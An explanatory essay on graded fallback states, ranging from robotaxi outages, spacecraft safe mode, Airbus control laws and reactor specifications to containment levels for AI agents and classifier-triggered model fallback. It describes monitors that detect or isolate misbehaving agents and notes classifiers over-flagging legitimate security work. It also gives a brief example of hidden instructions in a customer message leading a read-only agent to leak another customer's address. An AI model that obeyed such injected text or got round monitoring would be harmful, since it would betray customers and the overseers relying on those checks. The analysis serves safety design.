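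Police gave "system malfunction" as a preliminary explanation, but no official finding on the cause had appeared by early September 2026. In July, The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details, and that regulators were ending a freeze on new permits prompted by the outage. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a 5 September report on the service's partial return, still included no explanation from the company.

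Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought that a break in communication between the cars and Baidu's servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars stopped together. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports his view and describes how a passenger, Lu Guanggu, was in a car that stopped on the elevated Third Ring Road. An automated message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue". Analysts quoted by TechNode suspected that a communication fault or a flaw in the algorithms had triggered a "safe stop" mechanism whose designers had not allowed for a large-scale failure.

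Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) points out that robotaxis normally pull over to a safe place when something goes wrong, but these cars stopped where they were. Lu said that his car left the main carriageway only after the SOS system responded. If he is right, the car was still physically able to move and could have reached a safer position sooner.

If Zhu's guess is correct, the designers would have had good reason to stop the cars eventually, since a car without a link cannot get remote help. But a car could pull over without the link if it carried the software and map it needed to reach the nearest lay-by, just as each of Westinghouse's railway cars carried the air it needed to brake. The second test would still apply, because on an elevated road the nearest lay-by may be several kilometres away.

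### When pulling over is the dangerous choice

Requiring every robotaxi to leave the lane when something goes wrong would be too simple a rule, even after the incidents in San Francisco and Wuhan. In another San Francisco incident, on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her 20 feet (about 6 metres). *萝卜快跑”大规模故障后,自动驾驶牌照被曝暂停发放* (Gioino, 2026) also gives this distance in a survey of robotaxi failures.

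Clearing the lane is a sound response to many minor collisions. Here the car was already in the least harmful position available, and its programmed move to a supposedly safer one caused further injury. The first test is what the system can reach from its *present* condition. The manoeuvre worked as intended, but the software had that condition wrong.

Smith's comparison with a human driver handles this case better than a fixed rule about lanes. A careful driver would stay where she was after hitting someone, but she would not sit in the fast lane of a ring road because her phone had lost its signal. The comparison is harder to implement in software because the car has to detect which situation it is in. A designer might therefore keep the car still after a collision until a sensor or a person confirms that nobody is under it, and accept that some cars will block a lane after trivial bumps.

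### One cause and a thousand cars

The Cruise collision involved one car, but the rule that made it move was in the whole fleet's software, which Cruise recalled in 950 vehicles the following month. In San Francisco and Wuhan, the same trigger affected many cars on the same day. Engineers call such a trigger a *common cause*, a single event that makes several components fail or trip together.

An operator cannot tell from how often individual cars stop whether many will stop at once. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, each car has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping in a lane on any given day. If the cars stop independently, the operator deals with one stopped car a day on average, and with six or more on the same day only about once in four and a half years. In a second fleet, each car stops just as often, but only when a fault in a shared server stops all 1,000 at once, which happens once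 every 1,000 days.

The two fleets differ in how long the operator takes to clear the roads. Suppose it has two recovery crews and each needs 30 minutes per car. In the first fleet, a stopped car usually waits about half an hour. In the second, the crews clear four cars an hour and need 250 hours, or about ten days, to clear them all, even if the jams do not slow them down. Stopping in a lane might pass the third test if the car blocks a quiet street for half an hour, but it fails on any street if the car stays for ten days.

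Testing one car at a time will therefore mislead an operator about whether a fleet can stop safely. The operator needs to ask how many cars a single event could stop and whether it has enough people to move them. It can limit the number of cars stopped by dividing its servers by district or by releasing new software to a few cars before the rest. It can also give each car a way to leave the road without using the shared equipment.

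Sometimes stopping the entire fleet is right. If a software update has made cars run red lights, each hour of delay exposes more people to danger, and the operator should not keep most of the cars running just to avoid a jam. The operator can still allow a car that is about to leave a junction to finish crossing, pull over and let its passenger out before it shuts down, unless the fault makes driving those few hundred metres more dangerous than stopping immediately.

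Smith and fellow scholar Matt Wansley had called for plans for lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and recovery crews, and roads blocked by automated vehicles. In late 2024, a US federal advisory committee, since disbanded, also recommended emergency plans for transport systems. The kinds of failures that occurred in San Francisco and Wuhan were therefore foreseeable, even if nobody could have predicted when they would happen.

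### What the regulators have required

On 8 July 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wrote to developers of driverless cars about a pattern of cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to signs such as flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency calls this a "functional insufficiency" and rejects the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases (NHTSA, 2026). The phrase fits the hazards that ISO 21448 covers, which arise without any failure.

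The letter also bears on the third test. "Without unacceptable risk" has to include risk to people who never come near the car. A robotaxi parked across the entrance to a fire station may be in no danger, nor may its passenger, but it can delay a fire engine and lead to a death elsewhere.

The letter is a limited remedy. In it, NHTSA asks developers to concentrate on the problem, calls them to meetings by the end of July and reminds them of its enforcement powers, but it does not name any company, say how many incidents there were or set any technical requirement. In the accompanying announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the agency says it has begun work on performance standards for automated vehicles and on new safety guidance.

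California's rules are more specific. The state approved them on 28 April 2026, with some provisions taking effect at once and others later. Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* records the emergency response provisions as in force from 1 July. The state's own summary, California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), sets out what companies must do:

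- They must give emergency crews a two-way link with a response time of 30 seconds, and access to a manual override for the vehicle.
- When local emergency officials close an area electronically, companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes of receiving the message, and no more cars may enter.
- They must report system failures and *immobilizations*, cases in which a vehicle has become stuck.

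The department may also restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and operation in bad weather. Also from 1 July, police can issue a notice to the manufacturer when they see an alleged traffic violation by a driverless car (California DMV, *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements*, 2026).

The closure order would help when cars are working and someone needs them out of the way. It would help less in a repeat of Wuhan, if lost communication was the cause there, because the company would have to send the instruction over the failed link. Emergency crews could still use the manual override, but moving 100 cars by hand would be slow. A limit on fleet size protects most directly against a common cause because it caps the number of cars that one fault can strand. The reports on immobilizations should eventually supply the kind of figures that Waymo left out of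 its account of the blackout.

### Spacecraft that must not stop

Most robotic spacecraft have a *safe mode*. When the onboard computer detects a serious fault, it switches off nonessential equipment, points the solar panels at the Sun, and waits for instructions from Earth. This works very well between planets, where there is nothing to run into, sunlight supplies the power, and the craft can drift for days or weeks while engineers study the fault.

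Safe mode can ruin a mission when the craft arrives at a planet. To enter orbit, a spacecraft usually has to fire its engine at a particular point and for a particular time. If safe mode interrupts the burn, the craft flies past intact and may never get another chance. Engineers therefore suppress safe mode during such manoeuvres. If a computer or sensor fails, the craft switches to a spare and continues, so the design is fail-operational for about an hour.

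On 4 July 2015, ten days before NASA's New Horizons probe was due to fly past Pluto, its main computer became overloaded, and the probe switched to its backup computer and entered safe mode. Engineers had it back at work on 7 July, and lost only some minor observations. With a similar pause on 14 July, the probe would have missed the close view of Pluto it had travelled nine years to get. For the days around the flyby, engineers had planned a different response, called encounter mode, in which the probe would deal with a fault as best it could and return to its timetable without waiting for Earth, which was about four and a half hours away by radio signal.

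A small calculation shows how far the right response to an alarm can shift. If a mission is worth 100 when everything works and 0 when the craft is destroyed, and ignoring an alarm has probability *p* of destroying the craft, then the expected value of ignoring it is 100 × (1 − *p*).

- **During the cruise,** a stop costs a little time and leaves a value of, say, 99.9. Stopping is better if *p* is greater than 0.1 percent.
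- **During the burn into orbit,** a stop leaves only a few pictures taken in passing, worth perhaps 5. Stopping is better only if *p* is greater than 95 percent.

The alarm and the craft are the same in both cases, so the 950-fold change in the threshold comes entirely from the value of what remains after a stop.

Suppressing the normal fault response is also dangerous, because the craft will continue through some faults that destroy it. If someone forgets to restore the response afterwards, the craft runs that risk for no benefit. It makes sense to suppress the response only for faults the craft might survive, and to have the suppression expire on a timer. A robotaxi needs a small version of the same arrangement. If a routine fault appears while the car is on a railway level crossing, it should clear the tracks before stopping.

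### Halting the refund agent halfway

A software agent also has moments when it should not simply stop, though they may last only seconds. Suppose a customer cancels an order for an $80 pair of shoes before the shop has sent them. The refund agent cancels the order, tells the payment company to return the money, records the refund in the shop's accounts and writes to the customer. A halt can interrupt the agent between any two of these steps.

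| Last step completed | What the halt leaves behind | What the shop can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | An unanswered request | Leave it in the queue |
| Order cancelled | A customer with neither shoes nor money | Restore the order or make the payment |
| Money sent | A refund missing from the accounts | Confirm the payment, then record it |
| Refund recorded | A customer who has heard nothing | Send the message |

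An *undo* puts things back as they were. If the agent halts after cancelling the order, the shop can restore it, and the customer is no worse off than before she wrote. This works only while the shoes are still in stock. If another customer has bought the last pair, the shop has to complete the refund instead.

A *checkpoint* is a saved record of progress from which work can be resumed. If an agent halts after sending a refund but before saving that fact, the refund is still recorded as unpaid, and the agent pays the customer again after it restarts. To prevent this, the agent can save a unique reference number for the refund before paying and send that number with the payment. If the payment company receives the same number again, it recognizes the refund and sends no more money. Without such a number, recording the refund as paid before sending it could leave the customer unpaid if the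 agent halted between the two steps.

When a step cannot be undone, the shop needs a *compensating action*, a new step that makes up for the old one. The shop can ask for the money back if the agent has refunded the wrong customer, or send a correction if the agent has sent a mistaken message. Neither fully restores the original position, because the customer may refuse to return the money and the recipient has already read the mistake. This is a reason to put steps that are hard to reverse as late as possible.

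The sequence of the steps also determines who bears the loss. If the agent refunds the customer before it cancels her order, a halt between the two steps leaves her with both her money and a pair of shoes on the way. The shop may prefer that risk to leaving customers with neither, particularly if halts are rare.

The fleet problem arises again when the shop runs many copies of the agent. Suppose 200 copies are each handling a 60-second cancellation, with 3 seconds between cancelling the order and sending the money. If the shop halts all the copies at a random moment, it will leave an average of 10 customers (200 × 3/60) with neither shoes nor money. If it tells the copies to finish any cancellation they have begun but start nothing new, those 10 payments go through within 3 seconds.

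This kind of orderly halt suits a slow database or a rise in wrong decisions, where finishing 10 more refunds costs the shop $800 at worst. If an intruder has changed the account that receives the payments, the shop instead needs an immediate halt that cuts off the payment system, whatever stage each copy has reached, and leaves the checkpoints for an employee to work through. The designer should build both halts and specify in advance which reasons for a trip lead to which, because 3 seconds is too little time for anyone to decide.

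## The states between normal and shutdown

The refund agent's two middle states are for times when something is wrong but customers still need their refunds. Whether they help depends on what each state stops the agent from doing and how the system chooses between them.

### A formal definition

A graded scheme has four parts.

1. A finite set *S* of operating states.
2. For each state *s*, a set *A*(*s*) of the actions that the system may take in it.
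3. An order. State *t* is at least as restricted as state *s* if *s* permits everything that *t* permits, which we can write as *A*(*t*) ⊆ *A*(*s*).
4. A transition rule, which takes the present state and the readings so far and gives the next state.

The refund agent's four states have a single order from halted to normal, because each permits everything the previous one does and something more. Paying $300 with an employee's approval and paying $300 without it count as different actions, and the normal state permits both because the agent may still ask for approval.

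*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition in its survey of AI agents that help run networks and cloud services. Each rung of its "autonomy ladder" specifies which tools an agent may use to read information, which it may use to make changes, and which checks it cannot bypass. Unlike a rung, which describes the authority someone grants an agent, an operating state may change from one minute to the next.

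The order cannot rank every pair of states. Suppose one state lets the agent pay any refund on domestic orders, and another lets it pay refunds of up to $100 on any order. Each permits something that the other forbids, so neither is more restricted than the other.

The rule for moving between states often has to track past events. *JW-ASTClaw* (2026) describes an AI system for a solar telescope that counts failed attempts to reach its remote language model and steps down to simpler automation after three in a row. Because a single successful call restores the higher state, a poor connection could switch the system back and forth repeatedly.

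### The most conservative state wins

A system usually runs several checks at once, and they may indicate different states. A common rule is to move to the most restricted state indicated.

Shan, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward the Cognitive-Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence*, use this rule in a driverless racing car that runs at speeds approaching 256 km/h. The monitor covers the software that calculates the car's position and speed, and it has three modes. In normal mode the car races without extra limits, in degradation mode it drives more slowly and plans more cautiously, and in emergency stop it brakes at once and tries to hold its heading.

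Three checks feed the monitor:

- **Missing sensors.** The car makes an emergency stop if it loses its motion sensor, its wheel-speed sensors, or both of its ways of finding its position (satellite and laser scanner). If it loses only a separate speed sensor, it goes into degradation mode.
- **Conflicting speeds.** The monitor compares the separate speed sensor with the wheels and with the software's own estimate. A large disagreement causes an emergency stop, and this check never leads to degradation mode.
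- **Surprising readings.** The software predicts what each sensor should read. A moderate mismatch leads to degradation mode. A severe one causes an emergency stop if it affects the separate speed sensor, or the satellite and laser positions together.

A mismatch counts only if it appears in a large enough share of recent samples, so a single spike doesn't stop the car.

Suppose the laser position starts to drift while the satellite position stays good. The check for surprising readings returns "degradation" and the other two checks return "normal", so the car slows down. Then the front wheels slip, and their speed no longer matches the speed from the separate sensor. The check for conflicting speeds returns "emergency stop", so the car brakes regardless of what the other two checks return.

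The car only slows down if it loses the speed sensor, but it stops if two speed readings conflict. The software can ignore a sensor that has stopped sending data. When two readings conflict, though, one of them is wrong, and the wrong one may already have corrupted the car's estimate of its position.

Shan and colleagues leave the thresholds to each team. Their validation covers prediction, overtaking, recovery from a spin and driving on other circuits, but they report no rate of false or missed trips for the monitor. The scheme therefore illustrates the rule clearly but isn't evidence of how well it works.

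The rule has two drawbacks. Each added check can only make the system more restricted, so false trips accumulate. If each check independently causes a false trip on 1 percent of days, three checks cause one on about 3 percent of days and ten on almost 10 percent. The rule also assumes that the more restricted state is safer, but an emergency stop may not be safer when another car is close behind.

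When two checks lead to different states and neither state is stricter than the other, the cautious choice is to permit only what both states permit. In the earlier example, the agent could then pay refunds of up to $100 on domestic orders. The shop has to test this combination like any other state.

### What a restricted state can take away

There are five things that a designer can limit.

| What the state limits | Example for the refund agent |
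|---|---|
| Actions | It can no longer change the account that receives a refund |
| Domain | It handles domestic orders only |
| Speed or volume | It pays at most 20 refunds an hour |
| Autonomy | An employee approves each refund above $100 |
| Duration | It may stay in the restricted state for 24 hours, then drops to read-only unless someone has fixed the fault |

Most of these states have close equivalents in robotics. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists lower speed, a smaller workspace, the loss of a skill that depends on a faulty sensor, continuous supervision, and a limit to low-risk tasks.

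A volume limit reduces losses even when nobody knows which decisions are wrong. Suppose a fault makes the agent approve every request, the average refund is $50, and staff take three hours to notice. At 200 refunds an hour, the agent pays out $30,000 before they do. A limit of 20 an hour reduces that to $3,000, but it also sends 180 customers an hour to a queue, most of them with valid claims.

Requiring approval delays fewer people if the agent sends only large refunds for review, but its effectiveness depends on the employee who approves them. A time limit stops a temporary restriction from becoming permanent, though it doesn't prevent bad refunds in the meantime. Restrictions can easily become permanent when the restricted agent works well enough that nobody hurries to repair it.

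*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also requires a degraded mode to have an explicit boundary, rather than being normal operation with worse performance. If the shop's staff only add "be extra careful" to the agent's instructions, *A*(*s*) does not change and the agent is still in the normal state. The payment system should enforce the limit, since it can reject a $300 refund regardless of what the model produces. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) likewise recommends narrow permissions on each tool, so that an error in the model's reasoning cannot cause a safety incident.

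### Airbus flight control laws

The Airbus A320 has used a graded scheme since it began carrying passengers in 1988. Its computers turn the pilot's sidestick movements into commands to the elevators, ailerons and other control surfaces, following a set of rules called a *control law*. Airbus's *A320 Flight Crew Operating Manual* describes three main control laws.

| Function | Normal law | Alternate law | Direct law |
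|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on *g*, the load on the airframe | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limit on how far the nose can point up or down | Yes | No | No |
| Limit on bank angle | Yes | No | No |
| Stall | Computers prevent it | Gentle nose-down push, which the pilot can override | Warning only |
| Excessive speed | Computers raise the nose | Gentle nose-up push, which the pilot can override | Warning only |
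| Automatic pitch trim, which holds the nose steady without stick pressure | Yes | Yes | No |

In normal law the pilot can pull the stick all the way back and the aircraft will not stall. It also will not bank beyond 67 degrees, or exceed 2.5 *g* with the flaps retracted.

Alternate law removes the limits on nose attitude and bank angle, and reduces the protections against stalling and overspeed to gentle pushes. Some faults remove those pushes too. Direct law removes the remaining protections. The elevators then move in proportion to the stick, and the crew have to trim the aircraft by hand.

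The A320 usually stays in normal law after a single fault because spare computers and sensors take over. It switches to alternate law after larger losses, such as two of its three air data units, both of its elevator and aileron computers, or certain pairs of its hydraulic systems. It switches to direct law if it loses all three inertial references, which measure the aircraft's attitude and acceleration. It also normally switches from alternate to direct law when the crew lower the landing gear, so its state can change on the approach without a new fault.

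The order of these steps follows from what each function needs. The computers need reliable air data to prevent a stall and inertial data to hold a chosen *g*, while direct law needs neither. Another racing team's software also grades its stops so that each relies on fewer working parts than the one before. *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (2026) describes a "safe stop" that keeps replanning the car's path as it slows, an "emergency stop" that follows the last safe path already computed, and a "hard emergency" that applies all the brakes and points the wheels straight ahead.

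The Airbus scheme also shows that the formal definition is ambiguous about who is being restricted. Each step down restricts the computers further but lets the pilot do more, and in direct law she can stall the aircraft or roll it upside down. When a restriction on the machine also removes a protection for the person using it, that person needs to know at once. The A320's main display replaces green marks at the attitude limits with amber crosses, and in direct law it shows an instruction to use manual trim. Even so, a crew may struggle to fly an aircraft that has just lost its protections, as happened on Air France 447 (see "Handing control to a person").

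### Reactor modes and time limits for repair

US nuclear plants operate under technical specifications, which are part of each plant's licence. Federal regulation 10 CFR 50.36 requires these to include "limiting conditions for operation", which set the minimum level of working equipment a plant needs to run safely. If a plant falls below that level, its operator must shut the reactor down or take a remedial action that the specifications permit.

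The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes model specifications for each main reactor design. *Standard Technical Specifications: Westinghouse Plants* defines six modes, with temperatures that may vary by plant.

| Mode | Condition of the reactor |
|---|---|
| 1. Power operation | Chain reaction running, power above 5 percent |
| 2. Startup | Chain reaction running or nearly so, power at most 5 percent |
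| 3. Hot standby | Chain reaction stopped, coolant at 350°F (177°C) or more |
| 4. Hot shutdown | Coolant between 200°F and 350°F (93°C and 177°C) |
| 5. Cold shutdown | Coolant at 200°F or less |
| 6. Refuelling | Bolts on the reactor vessel's lid loosened or removed |

The specifications list the equipment required in each mode and set a deadline for responding to each loss of that equipment. For example, four channels measure the flow of neutrons, which rises and falls with the reactor's power. If two of the four read too high, the protection system drops the control rods and stops the chain reaction within seconds.

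When one of these channels fails, the model specifications give the operators 72 hours to repair it or set it permanently to "tripped". If they do neither, the plant must be in mode 3 by hour 78. A channel set to "tripped" counts as a high reading, so one more high reading from the remaining three will stop the reactor. The plant can then keep running at full power, though a false trip is more likely than before and a missed trip less likely.

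Other equipment has no such substitute. A Westinghouse plant has two sets of emergency cooling pumps, and if one set is out of service, the operators have 72 hours to restore it. If they fail to do so, they must then reach mode 3 within 6 hours and mode 4 within 12. When the specifications list no remedy for a loss, a general rule requires the operators to begin preparing to shut down within 1 hour and to reach mode 3 within 7 hours, mode 4 within 13 and mode 5 within 37. These intervals allow the plant to cool slowly enough to avoid straining the metal.

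In all these cases the reactor itself may be working perfectly, and the plant has lost only part of its protection. The NRC lets the plant keep operating for a fixed time if enough of the remaining protection still works.

A simple model shows why a deadline can be better than either stopping at once or waiting indefinitely. Suppose the refund agent's fraud checker breaks. Running without it costs the shop an extra $25 an hour in fraud, and moving the agent to read-only costs a one-time $600 for extra staff.

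- If the repair takes less than 24 hours, waiting is cheaper, since 24 × $25 = $600.
- If the repair takes longer, the shop should have moved to read-only immediately.

The shop doesn't know how long the repair will take. If it waits 24 hours and then steps down, it never pays more than twice what it would have paid had it known. A 10-hour repair costs $250, which is the lowest possible cost. A week-long repair costs $1,200, made up of $600 in fraud and $600 in staff, whereas stepping down immediately would have cost $600. The NRC bases its limits on engineering judgement and estimates of accident risk rather than on this formula, but the trade-off is similar.

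### Proposals for AI agents

Several recent papers propose graded states for AI agents. Three go into some detail, but none of the proposals has yet been tested on agents doing real work.

Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, start from the problem of halting halfway. If a bank abruptly terminates a trading agent, it may be left with half of a trade and exposed to losses on it. *MI9* therefore has four levels of containment:

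1. **Monitoring.** The agent keeps working, the monitor collects more data, and a person checks high-risk decisions.
2. **Planning intervention.** The agent finishes its current task but cannot start new plans or change its goals until someone has reviewed it.
3. **Tool restriction.** The agent loses certain tools or gets read-only versions of them.
4. **Isolation.** The agent runs in a closed environment where its tools return realistic replies but do nothing.

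In isolation, the refund agent would issue only simulated refunds, so no money would leave the shop's account and staff could study its decisions safely. Someone else would still have to give customers a real answer. The levels form an order in the formal sense only if each level keeps the restrictions of the earlier ones. For example, if an agent lost its tools at level 3 but could plan freely again, levels 2 and 3 would each permit something that the other forbids.

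*MI9* was tested on 1,033 invented scenarios. One language model wrote them, another produced the logs used for the comparison, and a language model also judged the results. *MI9* detected 99.8 percent of the violations but blocked only 58 percent of the attempts while they were under way. The better of two existing monitoring setups blocked 12 percent. The 58 percent matters more for a containment scheme, because detecting a wrong payment after the money has gone doesn't stop it. Wang and colleagues say that the framework still needs to be validated in live use.

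*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes a series of interventions that starts with slowing individual tool calls, moves on to pausing the agent and cutting it off from sensitive resources, and ends with a kill switch from which the agent cannot recover. It also describes read-only and search-only modes. Its most useful addition is a testable requirement for how quickly and reliably a transition must happen. In a hospital, for instance, the system might have to halt any unauthorized attempt to open a patient's record within 200 milliseconds, with 99.9 percent reliability. The paper sets out a validation plan with 50 to 100 test cases but reports no results.

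Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, concentrate on individual tasks. A task can be in any of 13 states, from "received" to "completed", "terminated" or "failed", and a table lists the permitted next states for each. At each decision, the system chooses one of six responses: proceed, proceed with a warning, retry, switch to another provider, escalate to a person, or terminate. For the system as a whole, they suggest degraded profiles, such as simple local rules when a remote model is unavailable, and require a record of the degraded mode so that nobody mistakes it for normal operation.

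AOS combines its signals differently from the racing car. In one worked example, the system scores its confidence in eight components of a task, including the data, the model and the policy. The scores range from 0.84 to 1.00, and their geometric mean is 0.91. The required level is 0.90, so the task proceeds with a warning. Under the most conservative rule, with the same level applied to each component, the task would have gone to another provider or to a person because of the model's score of 0.84 alone. Averaging causes fewer false trips, but it lets complete certainty about the policy make up for doubt about the model, even though certainty about the policy is not evidence that the model is right. Sharma and Shah acknowledge that their proposal has not been evaluated empirically on a large scale.

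The wider literature has the same gap. Bilal and colleagues found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or act on their own. So far, the case for graded states in AI agents rests mainly on the analogy with aircraft and power stations, and on the reasonable idea that an agent with fewer powers can do less damage.

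### Is a restricted state really less risky?

If *A*(*t*) ⊆ *A*(*s*), state *t* is at least as restrictive as state *s*, but the actions it permits can still do harm.

A read-only agent can still mislead the staff, who may send its drafts unchecked when they are busy. It can also leak private data. For example, a message to the shop could contain hidden instructions to include another customer's address in the reply. The agent could follow them by reading records and writing text, both of which the read-only state allows. The hospital example in *AGENTSAFE* has the same weakness. Its risk register includes an agent that leaks identifiable patient data while summarizing a case history, but its restricted mode still allows the agent to summarize the charts it is authorized to see.

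Read-only access protects records from changes but does little to keep them secret, so the shop needs to match the restriction to the suspected fault. If the agent approves too many refunds, the shop should limit payments. If someone may be manipulating the agent through messages, the shop should limit which records the agent can open, but it might safely let the agent keep paying $20 refunds based on the current order.

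Restricting an AI system's actions can also prevent it from correcting its mistakes. An agent that has lost access to the payment system cannot cancel a mistaken refund it sent a minute earlier. Airbus's direct law is an extreme case, because it removes every protection to keep the aircraft controllable with whatever still works.

Even a full shutdown can leave a serious hazard. On 20 March 1990, unit 1 of the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia was shut down for refuelling when a truck hit a support in the yard that supplied its outside power. One emergency generator was out of service for maintenance, and the other started and then stopped. Fuel goes on producing heat after the chain reaction ends, and for 36 minutes the plant had no power for the pumps that carried this heat away. The coolant warmed from about 90°F to 136°F (32°C to 58°C) before operators restored power, according to the NRC's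 investigation report, NUREG-1410. Although the shutdown had removed the danger of a runaway chain reaction, it had also allowed maintenance that left the plant with fewer defences.

Restricted states can still be useful. Capping the refund agent's payments limits what it can lose through wrong payments. But the designer has to establish which kinds of harm each state limits, and cannot infer this from the state's position between normal and shutdown.

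### How many states are worth having?

With more states, a system can match its response more closely to the severity of the fault, but each state needs tests and instructions, and people have to remember what it means.

The number of possible moves grows much faster than the number of states. A scheme with *n* states has up to *n* × (*n* − 1) moves between them, which is 12 for the refund agent's four states and 56 for eight. If the shop instead made each of the five kinds of restriction a separate on/off switch, it would have 2⁵ = 32 combinations and up to 992 moves. No team could rehearse them all, and an employee could not tell at a glance what the agent was allowed to do.

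The working schemes in this section have few states. The racing car has three modes, the A320 has three main laws and an emergency mechanical backup, and the Westinghouse specifications have six modes. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) uses five: nominal, detour, comfort stop, safe stop and emergency stop. Software can systematically check a scheme of that size for forbidden moves between states. People usually limit the number of states more than software does, especially when some states are rarely seen. An airline pilot may spend a whole career without encountering direct law outside a simulator.

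A state is worth having if some signal leads to it, people do something different when the system is in it, and it saves more than it costs to maintain. Suppose the refund agent has moderate trouble on 10 days a year. Without a restricted state that limits payments, the shop would have to make the agent read-only on those days, which costs $800 a day in staff time. With the limit, each day costs $200 in staff time and $150 in extra wrong refunds. The restricted state therefore saves $450 a day, or $4,500 a year, so it is worth having if testing it and training staff cost $3,000. Adding another state between restricted and read-only, which would save a further $100 on four of those days, would save only $400 a year and cost about as much to maintain as the restricted state.

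## Falling back to a less capable model

The restricted states described so far take powers away from a system but keep the same system running. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic put a different kind into wide use, in which a less capable *fallback model* answers in place of the main one. The switch may apply to one request, one conversation or one account, while everyone else continues to use the main model.

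Both companies had models that were unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and Anthropic also worried that its model could help with biological weapons. A fallback let the companies release these models to the public while withholding some of their capabilities.

### What happens to a flagged request

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the process of falling back to a less capable model for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, two of the company's models in autumn 2026.

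1. A *classifier*, an automated check that sorts text into categories, examines the request. It also examines everything else the model reads, such as files and web search results, so material the user never typed can trigger it.
2. If the classifier finds nothing of concern, the main model answers.
3. If it flags the request, a weaker model usually answers instead. The system blocks some requests outright, such as attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning.
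4. After a switch, the user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back.

Users can turn the automatic switch off, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation until they decide what to do.

The default is different for companies that build their own products on a model through an API, a channel for requests from one program to another. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June, the API blocks a flagged request and gives a reason, and developers must opt in to have a weaker model answer.

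| How the request arrives | What happens after a flag | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's apps | A weaker model answers | The answer and a notice naming the model |
| API, default setting | The system blocks the request | A refusal, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio" |
| API, fallback switched on | A weaker model answers | The answer and a record of which models worked on it |

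Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that a blocked request returns the status code 200, which on the web normally means success. A program that checks only that code will mistake a refusal for an answer. When a weaker model takes over, a marker in the reply shows where the switch happened, but later requests in the same conversation go straight to the weaker model and their replies carry no marker. To identify which model answered, the program has to read the usage record attached to each reply.

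The classifier can also fire when the main model is partway through an answer. If fallback is on, the weaker model continues from the text already written, so a single answer can come from two models.

Suppose the shop's refund agent runs on such an API, and a customer wants to return a home chemistry set. If the classifier flags the product description and the shop never switched fallback on, the API refuses the agent's request and the customer gets no decision. The system has failed closed, perhaps without anyone at the shop having chosen that. With fallback on, a less capable model makes the decision, but the shop may never have measured that model's error rate on refunds.

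### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs code, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier picks out anything related to cybersecurity. A slower reasoning model then checks whether the material is harmful, or high-risk and *dual-use*, meaning that both defenders and attackers could use it. OpenAI sent some of the high-risk traffic to an older model, GPT-5.2.

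OpenAI tested the second stage on deliberately difficult examples, including borderline cases and attacks that an earlier version had missed. The second stage caught 77.8 percent of the user prompts it should have flagged, but only 37.1 percent of the prompts it flagged should have been flagged. For the model's own responses, the figures were 88.8 and 24.1 percent, so about three in four flagged responses were acceptable. These percentages don't apply to ordinary traffic, which contains fewer hard cases and far more harmless requests. They reflect OpenAI's deliberate choice to catch dangerous requests even if that meant stopping some low-risk ones.

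The checks mostly applied to accounts rather than single requests. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the owner of an affected account could regain GPT-5.3-Codex by joining a programme called Trusted Access, which involves identity verification. This restriction is a *latch*, a rule that holds a system in a restricted state until someone deliberately releases it. Because the latch applies to the whole account, a developer can lose the better model for unrelated work after one suspicious task. OpenAI said it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

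For a while, some OpenAI customers could choose one model and get another without seeing a message about it. When OpenAI published that page, only a test version of its command-line tool showed users a message when they were rerouted, and the company promised to add the same message to its other products within days. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complained of "false triggers" and quoted a company statement that it still planned to add the notifications.

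OpenAI acknowledged that its monitors might occasionally flag legitimate security work or work unrelated to security, and asked users to report mistakes. Users at the time also blamed a software bug, reportedly fixed soon afterwards, for flagging some accounts in error. The *Cyber Safety* page does not mention a bug or say how many accounts were wrongly flagged.

OpenAI took a different approach on its API, where it says it may temporarily limit access to a model while it reviews suspicious activity. A notice quoted in the forum thread said that requests would then return an error code, "cyber_policy". An error is less convenient than an answer from a weaker model, but it lets the program detect that it has no answer.

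### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which the company offered only to vetted partners. In its launch post, Anthropic said that classifiers would look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for *distillation*, which means extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer those requests instead, and users would be told whenever this happened.

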